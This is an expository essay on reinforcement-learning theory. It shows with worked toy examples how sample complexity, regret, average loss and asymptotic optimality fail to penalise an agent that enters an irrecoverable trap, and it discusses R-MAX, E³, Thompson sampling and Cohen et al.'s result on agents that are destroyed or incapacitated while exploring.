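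The first claim in the verdict is easy to defend for the hundred-lever example. The systematic search earns more than the exit in every environment, so it ranks higher on any measure that scores more reward as better.

The criterion can favour exiting because it ignores failures at histories the agent never reaches. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a stricter standard that is a common target for agents, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum at every history, even those the agent never reaches. A learner in an unknown environment cannot meet this standard from the start. Sample complexity relaxes it by allowing a limited number of failures and counting only those at histories the agent reaches. The policy "always exit" fails the stricter standard at every history in the room, but it reaches only the first of them, so only one failure counts.

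The claim that MERL is not at fault needs more care. The numbers for the hundred-lever example are as follows.

| Agent or guarantee | Mistakes in the worst environment |
|---|---|
| Immediate exit | 1 |
| Systematic search | 99 |
| MERL, ties broken in list order | over 3.5 million |
| Leading factor of MERL's bound | 10¹⁰ |
| MERL's full bound | over 10²⁰ |

The trap accounts only for the difference between 1 and 99 mistakes, which any deterministic agent that stays in the room must incur. The increase from 99 to 3.5 million comes from MERL's long exploration phases and cautious tests, and the increases after that come from the generality of the bound. Even if the room had no exit, MERL would make more than 3.5 million mistakes where 99 are enough. Lattimore and colleagues are right that MERL should not be blamed for avoiding the trap, but this excuses only a small part of its poor performance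 in this class, and it would not excuse any poor performance in finite MDPs without traps.

### Three objections

The classes in question have ordinary features, although the classes themselves are unrealistic, as Lattimore and colleagues say, so perhaps a useful criterion need not handle them well. The cleaning robot near the open stairwell faces a known trap and an unknown task, and three levers are already enough for counting mistakes to favour the exit.

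The unrealistic part is that the fall is permanent. If someone carries the robot back upstairs every evening, a robot that throws itself down again each morning makes infinitely many mistakes, so falling no longer keeps its mistake count low. The objection therefore holds where the agent can always recover. Researchers often make a similar assumption, called ergodicity, but Lattimore and colleagues deliberately avoid it, and their theorems cover classes with permanent losses.

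A defender of the criterion could also reply that it was only meant to measure learning speed, and that nobody proposed building agents that minimise it. The literature gives some support to this reading. Kakade began by asking how much data an agent must collect to perform reinforcement learning successfully. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) describes sample complexity as the amount of experience needed to learn to behave well. The agent that exits has not learnt to behave well in the room, so on this reading its count of 1 is irrelevant.

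However, researchers do use the count to rank algorithms. Strehl and colleagues wrote that the definition captures the essence of measuring learning, and they regard fast learners as those that act poorly as few times as possible. By that standard, the agent that exits is the fastest learner in the hundred-lever class, although it learns nothing about the levers. A lower bound also concerns the minimum over all policies, including those that exit. Parr (2024) reproduces the passage by Strehl and colleagues in the lecture slides *Model Based RL and Exploration in RL/MDPs* and adds that the count "disconnects somewhat" from the rewards the agent receives.

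The defence does hold for comparisons between agents that stay in the room. The search makes 99 mistakes and MERL makes more than 3.5 million, which reflects a real difference in how fast they learn. But we cannot treat a low count as evidence of learning without checking how the agent achieved it. In his doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore counts sample complexity and regret among the losses that researchers traditionally minimise, and lists what the loss function should be among his open questions.

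The most practical objection is that a designer who knows where the trap is can forbid the agent to enter it. If the designer removes the exit from the list of actions, the best deterministic agent in the hundred-lever example searches and makes 99 mistakes. MERL's restriction to optimal policies has the same effect without an explicit ban.

But a ban on traps alone would miss similar cases. For example, the exit could be replaced by a one-way door to a second room with two levers, where the left lever always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right always gives 0. This room is not strictly a trap, because the agent's actions there still matter. But the agent already knows how to act optimally there, so going through the door counts as one mistake and no more follow. The agent's value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, while the search earns at least 36.97 in every environment. Counting mistakes favours any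 place that the agent cannot leave and where it already knows what to do, even if the agent gives up something much better to go there.

Forbidding all one-way doors would go too far. If the left lever in the second room gives a reward of 0.9, going through the door is worth 89.1, while the search is worth only 63.4 on average. A designer who gives the environments equal weight should then let the agent go through. The designer has to compare the rewards on both sides to decide which doors to close, and the count of mistakes does not include that information. A ban works well when someone can identify the dangerous action in advance and nothing behind it is worth having, but there is no single action to forbid when the dangerous action differs between environments.

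## When the agent cannot know which action is fatal

Kosoy's trap and its mirror image amount to two environments with the same two buttons. One button gives reward 1 at every press, and the other leads to reward 0 forever. The left button is the good one in the first environment and the right button is the good one in the second, but the agent does not know which environment it is in. Kosoy uses this pair to show that no algorithm can guarantee avoiding traps in an arbitrary environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has a similar pair of environments with the actions swapped, and credits it to a 2005 work by Hutter. As before, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1.

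### Why every policy loses half the reward somewhere

Let p be the probability that a policy presses the left button first. This probability is the same in both environments because the agent has not observed anything yet. If the left button is fatal, the agent survives the first press with probability 1 − p, so the policy's value is at most 100(1 − p). If the right button is fatal, the policy's value is at most 100p. These bounds add to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or less. The optimal value is 100 in both environments, so every policy, randomised or not, loses at least half of the available reward in expectation in at least one of them.

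Learning can't help, because the agent finds out which button is fatal only by pressing one, and by then it has already taken the risk. The problem remains without discounting. Over T undiscounted steps, the expected losses in the two environments are (1 − p)T and pT, so the agent expects to lose at least T/2 in one of them, however large T is. The proof fails only if the agent gets a second chance, such as when the environment resets, or if it can ask someone who knows which button is fatal, as Kosoy and Plaut et al. propose.

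The size of the unavoidable loss depends on how common fatal actions are. Suppose exactly one of 100 buttons is fatal. For any policy, there is at least one button that it presses first with a probability of at least 1 in 100. In the environment where that button is fatal, the policy loses on average at least 1 of the 100 units of reward available. If 99 of the 100 buttons are fatal, it loses on average at least 99 units in some environment.

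### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agent chooses a button by tossing a coin and keeps pressing it if it gives a reward. At the first step, its value is 50 in both environments. The optimal value is 100, so this step counts as a mistake. If the agent chose the right button, its value from then on is 100, which is optimal. If it chose the wrong one, it is in the trap, where its value is 0 and the optimal value is also 0. It makes no further mistakes in either case, so its sample complexity is exactly 1, even though it ends up in the trap half the time.

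No policy has a lower count than the coin toss, because every policy has a first-step value of 50 or less in at least one environment, which makes that step a mistake for any ε below 50. The coin toss also guarantees a value of 50, the highest any policy can guarantee, whereas the policy with the lowest count in the hundred-lever example earned nothing.

The count is still a crude guide. An agent that presses left first and stays if the button gives a reward also makes at most one mistake, but its value is 100 in one environment and 0 in the other. Another agent might ignore what it has learnt and toss a new coin before every press, so it is certain to enter the trap eventually. Until then its value is about 0.99, so every press up to and including the fatal one is a mistake. It makes more than Λ mistakes with probability 0.5^Λ, which first falls below δ = 0.05 at Λ = 5.

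| Policy | Sample complexity at δ = 0.05 | Value in the worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then the same button | 1 | 50 |
| Left first, then left again if it pays | 1 | 0 |
| Left once, then right | 2 | 0 |
| A new coin toss before every press | 5 | 0.99 |

An agent that survives its first press knows from the second step on which button leads to the trap. The policies in the last two rows still enter the trap, and this adds only a few mistakes to their counts.

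### How R-MAX chooses what to try

MERL never takes the exit in the hundred-lever example, but it presses one of the two buttons, because each is optimal in one of its models. Algorithms that start with less knowledge run greater risks. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase, such as those designed for very general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter. R-MAX does not explore at random, but it favours actions it has not tried.

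*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts the agent with a complete but fictitious model in which every action gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum continues forever. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in a given state, the observed results replace the fictitious ones for that action in that state. The agent always follows the policy that is optimal in its current model, and never explicitly decides whether to explore.

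For discounted rewards, Strehl and colleagues write the rule as a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. If the agent has tried a in s fewer than m times, then Q(s, a) is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. After m tries it becomes

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where R̂ is the average reward over the first m tries, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ in s′. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

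At the start both buttons have an estimate of 100, so the first press is arbitrary. Suppose the agent presses left and that button gives a reward of 1. After m presses, the left button's estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which ties with the untried right button. R-MAX then stays out of the trap only if it breaks ties in favour of the button it has already tried.

If the good button gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, its estimate after m presses is 0.9 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.9, while the untried button is still at 100. R-MAX therefore presses the fatal button, although the good one would have kept giving 0.9 forever. It enters the trap in both environments, whichever button it tries first. Inside the trap, two more untried actions have estimates of 100, and the agent takes each of them m times before the estimates drop to 0. If m is greater than 1, the fatal button keeps its estimate of 100 because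 the agent can't go back to it.

R-MAX makes one mistake if it begins with the fatal button. If it begins with the good button and m is at least 676, it makes 677 mistakes, because the coming loss of 90 lowers R-MAX's value in advance, as a planned exit did in the hundred-lever example.

A designer who knows about a trap can keep R-MAX out of it by lowering the starting estimate for the action that leads there. Strehl and colleagues allow any starting estimate that is at least the true value of taking the action and then acting optimally. In the hundred-lever example, the exit is worth 0 in every environment, so the designer can set its estimate to 0, and R-MAX will never take it. Otherwise the exit starts with an estimate of 100, like any other untried action. In the two-button example, with a payment of 1, each button is worth 100 in one of the environments. A starting estimate that is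 valid in both environments must be at least 100 for both buttons, so it can't rule out the fatal one.

### Why the guarantee survives the trap

R-MAX is PAC-MDP even though it can enter traps in this way. Strehl and colleagues derive the guarantee from three conditions that must hold with high probability at every step.

1. The agent's estimate for each state is at most ε below the true optimal value.
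2. The estimate is at most ε above what the agent's current policy would earn if the insufficiently tried actions were as good as assumed.
3. There is a limit on how often the agent changes its estimates or takes an insufficiently tried action. In R-MAX an action counts as insufficiently tried only for its first m tries in each state, so with S states and A actions there are at most SAm such tries.

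Now take a single step t. Let W be the event that the agent changes an estimate or takes an insufficiently tried action within the next H steps, where H is an effective horizon of about 691 steps. As long as W does not occur, the agent behaves as its current model assumes. Its value over those steps is therefore at least

V*(h_t) − 3ε − 2V_max · P(W),

where V_max, here 100, is an upper bound on all values. If P(W) is below ε/(2V_max), or 1 in 2,000, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the optimum. If P(W) is larger, the step may be a mistake, but the agent then has a real chance of using up one of its limited number of tries or changes. With high probability it therefore makes only a limited number of such mistakes.

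The fatal press uses up one try. Afterwards V*(h_t) is 0, so every policy is optimal. None of the three conditions requires that the agent can return to an earlier state or that the optimal value stays as high as it was. The proof allows for m tries of the fatal button, but only one takes place. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for two states and two actions is 8 × 10¹⁵, far above the 677 mistakes.

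### Why researchers compare from the current history

The researchers who developed these criteria knew that a learner can ruin its prospects early on. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) presented E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), a forerunner of R-MAX. A learner judged by its average reward per step can recover from what they call its "youthful mistakes", because a poor start hardly affects a long average, but one judged by discounted reward cannot, because discounting gives most of the weight to the early steps.

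In the search through 1,000 levers, the agent's average reward approaches 1 even if the good lever comes last, but its discounted value from the start is then close to 0. Even a single failed pull lowers that discounted value by more than ε, so almost every learner would fail if it had to be near-optimal from the first step, with or without traps.

Kearns and Singh therefore ask for less. After a polynomial number of steps, the algorithm must halt in some state i and output a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

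V^π̂(i) ≥ V*(i) − ε.

The policy has to be near-optimal from the state where the agent now stands, as though time began again there.

Kearns and Singh's criterion has the same weakness as counting mistakes, because an agent in a trap passes it. In the two-button example, an agent can press either button once and halt. If the button gave a reward, the agent outputs "press this button for ever", which has a value of 100. If not, any policy passes, since its value and the optimal value are both 0. In the hundred-lever example, an agent can take the exit, halt and pass after one action, while a systematic search may need 99 pulls to identify the good lever.

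E³ itself passes in this way. In a state it does not yet know well, it takes the action it has tried least often. It therefore presses one button and, if it survives, the other, so it is in the trap within two steps. This is the third policy in the table above. E³ then keeps trying actions in the trap until it has enough data, finds that no policy there earns more than 0, and halts with a policy that is optimal from its current state.

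Using average reward does not solve the problem if there are regions that the agent can't leave. For such MDPs, Kearns and Singh suggest two options. The first is again to ask only for a near-optimal policy from the state reached. The second is to compare the agent's reward with the lowest long-run reward that a policy earns over all starting states. In the two-button example, the trap is one of these states, so the lowest reward is 0 for every policy, and an agent in the trap meets this standard too.

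Brafman and Tennenholtz also take the lowest value over starting states, and defend this as "the only reasonable choice". They imagine a first state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, and can't conclude that this action is good without trying the others. It can learn to act well only in states it can visit often enough. They add that their results are mainly of interest when every state is reachable from every other, a condition that excludes traps.

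In 2008, Strehl and Littman considered other ways to measure a learning algorithm's performance. They ruled out requiring near-optimal discounted reward from the initial state, because an agent in an unknown environment inevitably makes early mistakes, and discounted later rewards count for too little to make up for them. Another candidate averages the discounted reward from each visited state. But in a long run almost every reward enters the sum with the same total weight, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the measure reduces to average reward and the discount factor no longer matters. Kearns and Singh's criterion is achievable, but it judges only the policy that the algorithm outputs at the end, which separates learning from evaluation.

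Kakade's count removes this separation. E³'s guarantee for discounted rewards applies only to the state where it halts, whereas Kakade's covers every state the agent visits, except for a limited number of steps. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes the change as going back over the agent's experience and marking some actions as exploration, with a guarantee that the rest follow a near-optimal policy. In the two-button example, one press is marked as exploration, and everything the agent does in the trap afterwards counts as near-optimal.

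### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Fairness was another reason not to compare learners from the start. Strehl and Littman describe a case where the first action leads to one of two disjoint regions, one rich and one poor. They use it to explain why some researchers assumed resets: without them, a criterion could unfairly penalise learners for a wrong but arbitrary first choice. Comparing from the current history also avoids this. If the best policy is worth 90 in the rich region and 10 in the poor one, a learner that lands in the poor region only has to come close to 10. It makes further mistakes if it acts badly there, so the count still measures how fast it learns.

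This argument depends on the choice being arbitrary. The first press in the two-button example is arbitrary because the agent has no reason to prefer either button, but taking the known exit in the hundred-lever example is not. Still, V*(h_t) is 0 in both traps, so the agent makes no more mistakes in either one, even though no policy could rule out the loss in the two-button example and the agent could easily have avoided the loss in the hundred-lever example.

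The agent has a reason to enter the trap only in the hundred-lever example, where it can choose the trap and lowers its mistake count by doing so. In the two-button example, every policy makes a mistake in at least one environment, and the agent can't press the fatal button on purpose because it doesn't know which one it is.

Counting mistakes against the best value from the start ranked policies correctly in the hundred-lever example, but it doesn't work here. Every policy has a probability of at least one half of entering the trap at the first press in at least one of the two environments. Once in the trap, it is 100 below the best value from the start at every later step, so it makes infinitely many mistakes. No policy therefore has a finite sample complexity for any δ of one half or less, and the measure can't distinguish a sensible policy from one that tosses a coin before every press.

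An agent can avoid some unknown traps by accepting a lower reward. Suppose we add a third button that gives a reward of 0.6 at every press in both environments and never leads to the trap. An agent that presses only this button has a value of 60 in both environments, compared with 50 for an agent that tosses the coin. But its value is 40 below the optimum at every step, so it makes infinitely many mistakes, while the agent that tosses the coin makes one. The same happens if the safe button gives 0.99. The agent's value is then 99, which is still more than 0.1 below the optimum, so counting mistakes favours an even chance of 100 or 0 over a certain 99.

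## Average loss and asymptotic optimality: measures that keep the same flaw

When Strehl and Littman adopted Kakade's count as their standard in 2008, they pointed out a weakness unrelated to traps. The count is based on the expected value of an algorithm's policy, not on the rewards the algorithm receives while running. They therefore introduced average loss, which uses those rewards. Other researchers have since proposed several forms of regret for discounted problems, and a separate line of work requires only that the agent eventually become optimal. But all these measures compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current state. In the hundred-lever example, taking the exit scores at least as well as searching on every one of them.

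### Average loss

Suppose an agent runs for H steps, passing through states s₁, …, s_H and receiving rewards r₁, …, r_H. Its loss at step t is

il(t) = V*(s_t) − (r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−t) r_H),

which is the optimal value of the current state minus the discounted rewards that the agent collects from then until the end of the run. The average loss is the mean of il(1), …, il(H). An algorithm is efficient in this sense if, for any ε and δ, there is a run of polynomial length on which its average loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

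In environment 100, the search finds the good lever last. With H = 10,000, the agent that exits has a loss of 100 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so its average loss is 0.01. The search's losses total 13,560, an average of 1.36.

Only 3,660 of this total comes from the failed pulls. The other 9,900 comes from the end of the run, because V*(s_t) includes rewards after step H, while the agent's own rewards stop there. At the last step the agent pulls the right lever and receives 1, but the optimal value is 100, so the loss is 99. At the step before, the loss is 98.01, and it keeps shrinking at earlier steps. Even an agent that knew the right lever from the start would have an average loss of 0.99, which is 99 times that of the exit. Outside the room the optimal value is 0, so stopping the run there adds no loss.

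These average losses shrink as the run gets longer, but at different rates. The average loss falls below 0.1 after 1,000 steps for the exit, 99,000 steps for the agent that knows the right lever, and about 135,600 steps for the search.

Strehl and Littman knew about the cut-off and treated it as a technical difficulty. Their proofs use an adjusted loss, which counts the rewards over a fixed number of steps from each step t and then adds the discounted value of acting optimally from the state the agent has reached. If we average over 10,000 steps and look 1,000 steps ahead from each, the agent that knows the right lever has an adjusted loss of 0, as it should. The search has 0.37 and the exit still has 0.01, so the cut-off exaggerates the exit's lead but does not cause it.

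The flaw comes from subtracting V*(s_t). Strehl and Littman had observed that averaging the discounted rewards from every visited state makes the discount factor irrelevant, and they proposed average loss partly to avoid this. In the example, though, the average they rejected gives the right ranking, because the search's discounted rewards average 98.6 over the 10,000 steps and the exit's average 0.

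### From few mistakes to low average loss

Strehl and Littman prove that low sample complexity implies low average loss. If an algorithm makes at most C mistakes of size ε with probability at least 1 − δ, then its adjusted average loss over enough steps is at most 3ε with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

1. The rewards that the agent receives differ from what its policy earns on average. Over a long run, good and bad luck nearly cancel, which leaves at most ε.
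2. At most C steps are mistakes, and each can cost up to 1/(1 − γ). Averaged over T steps, they contribute at most C/((1 − γ)T), which is no more than ε once T reaches C/((1 − γ)ε).
3. At every other step the policy is within ε of optimal.

Nothing in the hundred-lever example is random, so the first part is zero. With ε = 0.1, the second part requires 1,000 steps for the exit, where C = 1, and 99,000 for the search, where C = 99. The exit therefore keeps the advantage under the theorem that it had in the mistake count.

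The paper concludes that its result "validates the use of sample complexity as a performance metric", because a low average loss guarantees the agent a return close to that of an optimal agent. This is true if the optimal agent starts wherever the learner has ended up. The paper's experiments compare algorithms on two small MDPs using a simpler measure, the total reward over the first 5,000 steps. On that measure, the search scores 4,901 in its worst environment and the exit scores 0.

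### Regret at the visited states

Regret usually means the reward that an agent forgoes compared with the best policy from the start. In discounted problems the word often means something else. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define the regret over T steps as

Regret(T) = Σ [V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where V^π(s_t) is the value of continuing with the learning algorithm from step t. This is the sum of gaps that came to 3,660 for the search and 100 for the exit. The exit has the higher regret only at T = 1, when the search's is 63. From the second step on, the search's regret is higher.

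The exit has lower regret than the search in 86 of the 100 environments, not only in environment 100, the search's worst case. The exceptions are the environments in which one of the first 14 levers gives a reward. If we weight the environments equally, the search's average regret is 1,326.

He et al. present an algorithm, UCBVI-γ, whose regret over a long run of T steps is at most of the order of √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 for S states and A actions. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in every MDP. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average gap per step tends to zero. The bound on UCBVI-γ's regret applies even when the agent can enter states it cannot leave.

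He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, because there are no restarts. They therefore say that neither their definition of regret nor sample complexity ensures that the agent learns a good policy, and they consider this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs. That fairly describes the two-button example, but in the hundred-lever example a different measure would remove the limitation.

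Other versions of the definition don't help. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) replaces the value of the whole learning algorithm with the value of following its step-t policy for ever. At each of its first 99 steps, the search pulls a useless lever, and pulling that lever for ever is worth 0. Under this definition, the search's regret is 9,900, while the exit's is still 100.

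### Regret from the rewards received

Earlier in the same year, Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proposed a measure that uses the rewards received. They were concerned with learners that have limited time. In their example, a learner starts in a region with rewards between 0 and 1, and a richer region with rewards between 2 and 3 lies beyond N states that each cost 1 to cross. If the learner has fewer than N steps left, it should stay where it is, yet a comparison with the best long-run average would penalise it for staying. Their γ-regret is

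Regret_γ(T) = Σ [(1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r_t],

where the discount factor determines how far ahead the comparison looks. The factor 1 − γ turns the optimal value into an equivalent steady reward per step, which is 1 in the room with the levers and 0 outside it.

In environment 100, the search receives 0 instead of 1 at each of its first 99 steps and then always receives 1, so its γ-regret is 99. Taking the exit adds 1 to the γ-regret at the first step. After that, the agent receives 0 and is compared against 0, so the total stays at 1. Both totals equal the mistake counts, although γ-regret doesn't count mistakes or use ε.

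The loss of a single action, ℓ_t = V*(s_t) − r_t − γV*(s_{t+1}), was 100 for the exit. To see where the other 99 went, we can rearrange this definition:

(1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r_t = ℓ_t − γ[V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1})].

The left-hand side is what one step adds to γ-regret. The right-hand side is the loss due to the action, minus 99 per cent of any fall in the optimal value, so the deduction is larger when the action does more damage to the agent's prospects. A failed pull leaves the optimal value at 100, so nothing is deducted and the step adds the full loss of 1. The exit lowers the optimal value from 100 to 0, so the deduction is 99.

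γ-regret does avoid one oddity of counting mistakes. An agent in environment 1 that pulls the right lever until it leaves at step 1,000 makes 688 mistakes, most of them while it is still earning the maximum. Its γ-regret is 0 for the first 999 steps and 1 afterwards. Liu and Su had this kind of case in mind when they objected that a learner can be optimal over T steps and still have a very large sample complexity because of what it does later.

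Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, defend γ-regret. They acknowledge that it may look weaker than ordinary regret because it follows the agent's own trajectory, but they see this as an advantage because it allows regret to grow more slowly than T without any assumption about which states the agent can reach. They show that if the agent can get from any state to any other, low γ-regret also keeps regret against the best long-run average low. Such an MDP has no traps, and γ-regret is a sound measure there.

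With traps, this advantage has a drawback. In the two-button example, an agent that tosses a new coin before every press is certain to enter the trap eventually. Each press before then adds 0 to its γ-regret, and the press that enters the trap adds 1. An agent that tosses one coin and then keeps the good button also has a γ-regret of 1 in its worse case. The bound on γ-regret holds in this environment only because entering the trap adds so little to the measure.

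*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) distinguishes its criterion from these measures. The criterion requires a policy that is good from the initial states, and the learner has an action that resets it to one of those states. An agent could also use that action to leave the trap.

### What remains after a bad start

*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) calls the gap V* − V^π at a later step "residual regret". It splits the total loss from the start into the reward missed so far, the loss due to reaching a worse state, and the residual regret. After one step in environment 100, with all losses discounted to the first step, the two agents compare as follows.

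| Part of the loss | Search | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward missed at the first step | 1 | 1 |
| Loss due to the state reached | 0 | 99 |
| Residual regret | 62.03 | 0 |
| Total loss from the start | 63.03 | 100 |

Regret as defined by He and colleagues is the sum of the residual regret at every step, so it includes the exit's loss of 99 only once, in the gap at the first step.

Adelman and colleagues concentrate on residual regret because it's the only part the agent can still influence from that step on. This is right for an agent deciding what to do next. But someone choosing between learning algorithms does so before the first step, when the choice can still affect all three parts. The distinction matters less in the cases their theorem covers. They show that the expected residual regret of one learning method falls to zero exponentially fast, under an assumption that excludes regions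 the agent cannot leave.

### Asymptotic optimality

A measure can also ignore how much the agent loses while learning and ask only whether the gap disappears in the end. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in each of them,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the history that the policy itself produces. Since that history may be random, "tends to zero" has several possible meanings, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, set out.

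Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to tend to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires only that the average of the gaps up to step t tends to zero with probability 1, so large gaps may recur if they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter introduced both forms in 2011. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step t to tend to zero. Because the gap is bounded and never negative, this is equivalent to requiring that the probability of an ε-sized mistake at step t tends to zero. Optimality in mean therefore resembles the PAC criterion with no limit on how long learning takes.

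The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Consider three agents that have already found the good lever.

The first agent pulls a useless lever at steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. The gap returns to 1 each time, but the average gap tends to zero.

The second agent divides time into blocks of 1,000 steps. At the start of block n it pulls a useless lever with probability 1/n, and if it does, it keeps pulling useless levers until the block ends. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to waste infinitely many blocks. Each time, the gap rises to nearly 100. But the chance of wasting a block tends to zero, and so does the share of wasted time.

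The third does the same with blocks that double in length. The chance of a wasted block still tends to zero, but by the end of a wasted block the agent has spent about half of all its steps so far on useless levers, so the average gap is around 50 or more.

| Agent | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless pulls at steps 1,000, 10,000, … | no | no | yes |
| Random wasted blocks of equal length | no | yes | yes |
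| Random wasted blocks of doubling length | no | yes | no |
| Systematic search | yes | yes | yes |
| Immediate exit | yes | yes | yes |

The agent that exits has a gap of zero from the second step on, in every environment, so it satisfies all three forms. The agent that searches also satisfies them, because its gap is zero from step 100 at the latest. Asymptotic optimality therefore doesn't favour the trap in this class, unlike the count of mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish between the two agents. It is also satisfied by an agent that pulls lever 1 a million times before it starts to look for the right one, and by one that pulls the right lever for a thousand steps and then exits.

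The reason is again that V*(h_t) is conditioned on the history. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) remarks that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally".

### Leike's case for asymptotic optimality

In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike defends this permissive criterion by arguing that the alternatives are worse when the class of environments is very large. For the class of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any accuracy, he argues that the other notions of optimality either count every policy as optimal or depend on an arbitrary choice.

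Pareto optimality is an example of the first problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the hundred-lever class, the exit is not Pareto optimal, because the search earns more in all 100 environments. But the class of all computable environments also includes one where the levers are worthless and the exit leads to a reward of 1 forever, so the search no longer does at least as well as the exit in every environment. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this larger class.

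The second problem affects measures that average over environments, weighting each by its prior probability. One is Legg–Hutter intelligence, roughly a policy's average reward across all computable environments. Another underlies AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises this kind of average. Leike and colleagues report that a bad choice of weights can make such an agent follow almost any policy that earns some reward, even a poor one. The agent never explores enough to discover that its weights are misleading.

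Asymptotic optimality has neither defect in this class. It uses no weights, and it rules out many policies, such as always pulling lever 1. It is also achievable, since Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the hundred-lever class it never takes the exit, because the best policy in every environment it can draw is to pull a lever.

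The argument about arbitrary weights doesn't apply to the hundred-lever class, where the search ranks above the exit under every choice of weights. It matters when one policy is better in some environments and the other is better in others, which is always the case in the class of all computable environments.

Leike also acknowledges drawbacks. He and his co-authors expect that no rate of convergence is possible for such large classes, so the guarantee doesn't cover any particular number of steps. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often and for long stretches, and a deterministic policy can't achieve the strong form. Their bound on ordinary regret also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The thesis describes exploration as dangerous and liable to lose reward, since it may lead the agent into traps, and states that it isn't generally clear how an agent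 should balance this danger against the possible gain.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent must take risks

In some classes, asymptotic optimality drives agents into traps as well as failing to penalise them. In the two-button example with a third, safe button, an agent that always presses the safe button has a value of 60. This stays 40 below the optimum, so the agent fails every form of asymptotic optimality.

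While an agent presses only the safe button, it learns nothing about the other two, so its values in the two environments add up to at most 120, whatever it plans to do next. The optimal values add up to 200, so the two gaps total at least 80. To be asymptotically optimal in both environments, the agent must therefore eventually press one of the risky buttons, with probability 1. In at least one of the environments, that press is fatal with probability at least one half.

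Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result for agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. It means that no sequence of actions makes the agent's value approach 1, where values are rescaled so that the maximum is 1. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, but not over most of the agent's horizon.

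The theorem applies to any event that an agent's actions might cause. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed sequence of actions would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and No Heaven holds, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible in this sense.

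The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often, which holds because the class of environments is so large. Suppose the agent stopped trying some course of action in some situation. Some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has seen, but in it this course of action would from now on lead to the maximum reward forever. The agent would behave the same way there and never find out. Under No Heaven, the agent's present value is clearly below the maximum, so its value in that other environment would never approach the maximum available there.

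Even an unlikely accident will eventually happen unless the opportunities for it run out. If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of causing the accident, the chance that it has not happened falls below 1 per cent after 459 trials and continues towards zero.

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's destruction. The agent either is destroyed or eventually loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, but argue that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing those means indicates a large loss of ability. They leave open what counts as destruction, but allow it to mean that all future rewards are 0, as they are after the exit.

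The hundred-lever room does not satisfy No Heaven, because the good lever gives the maximum reward forever. Suppose instead that it pays 0.9, and that the agent must be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments rather than in the original 100. The agent can take the exit at any step while it is in the room, and there is no other way out, so the exit stays accessible until the agent takes it. The theorem implies that the agent takes the exit with probability 1, even if it found the good lever long before. It gives up a value of 90 for a value of 0, and is optimal from then on.

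This result depends on the agent's ignorance. In the class of 100 environments, the agent knows that the exit is a trap, so its search can be asymptotically optimal without any risk. In the class of all computable environments, no amount of evidence from inside the room proves that the exit is bad. Cohen and colleagues stress that their theorem applies to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. They chose this setting to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small MDP with every state in view.

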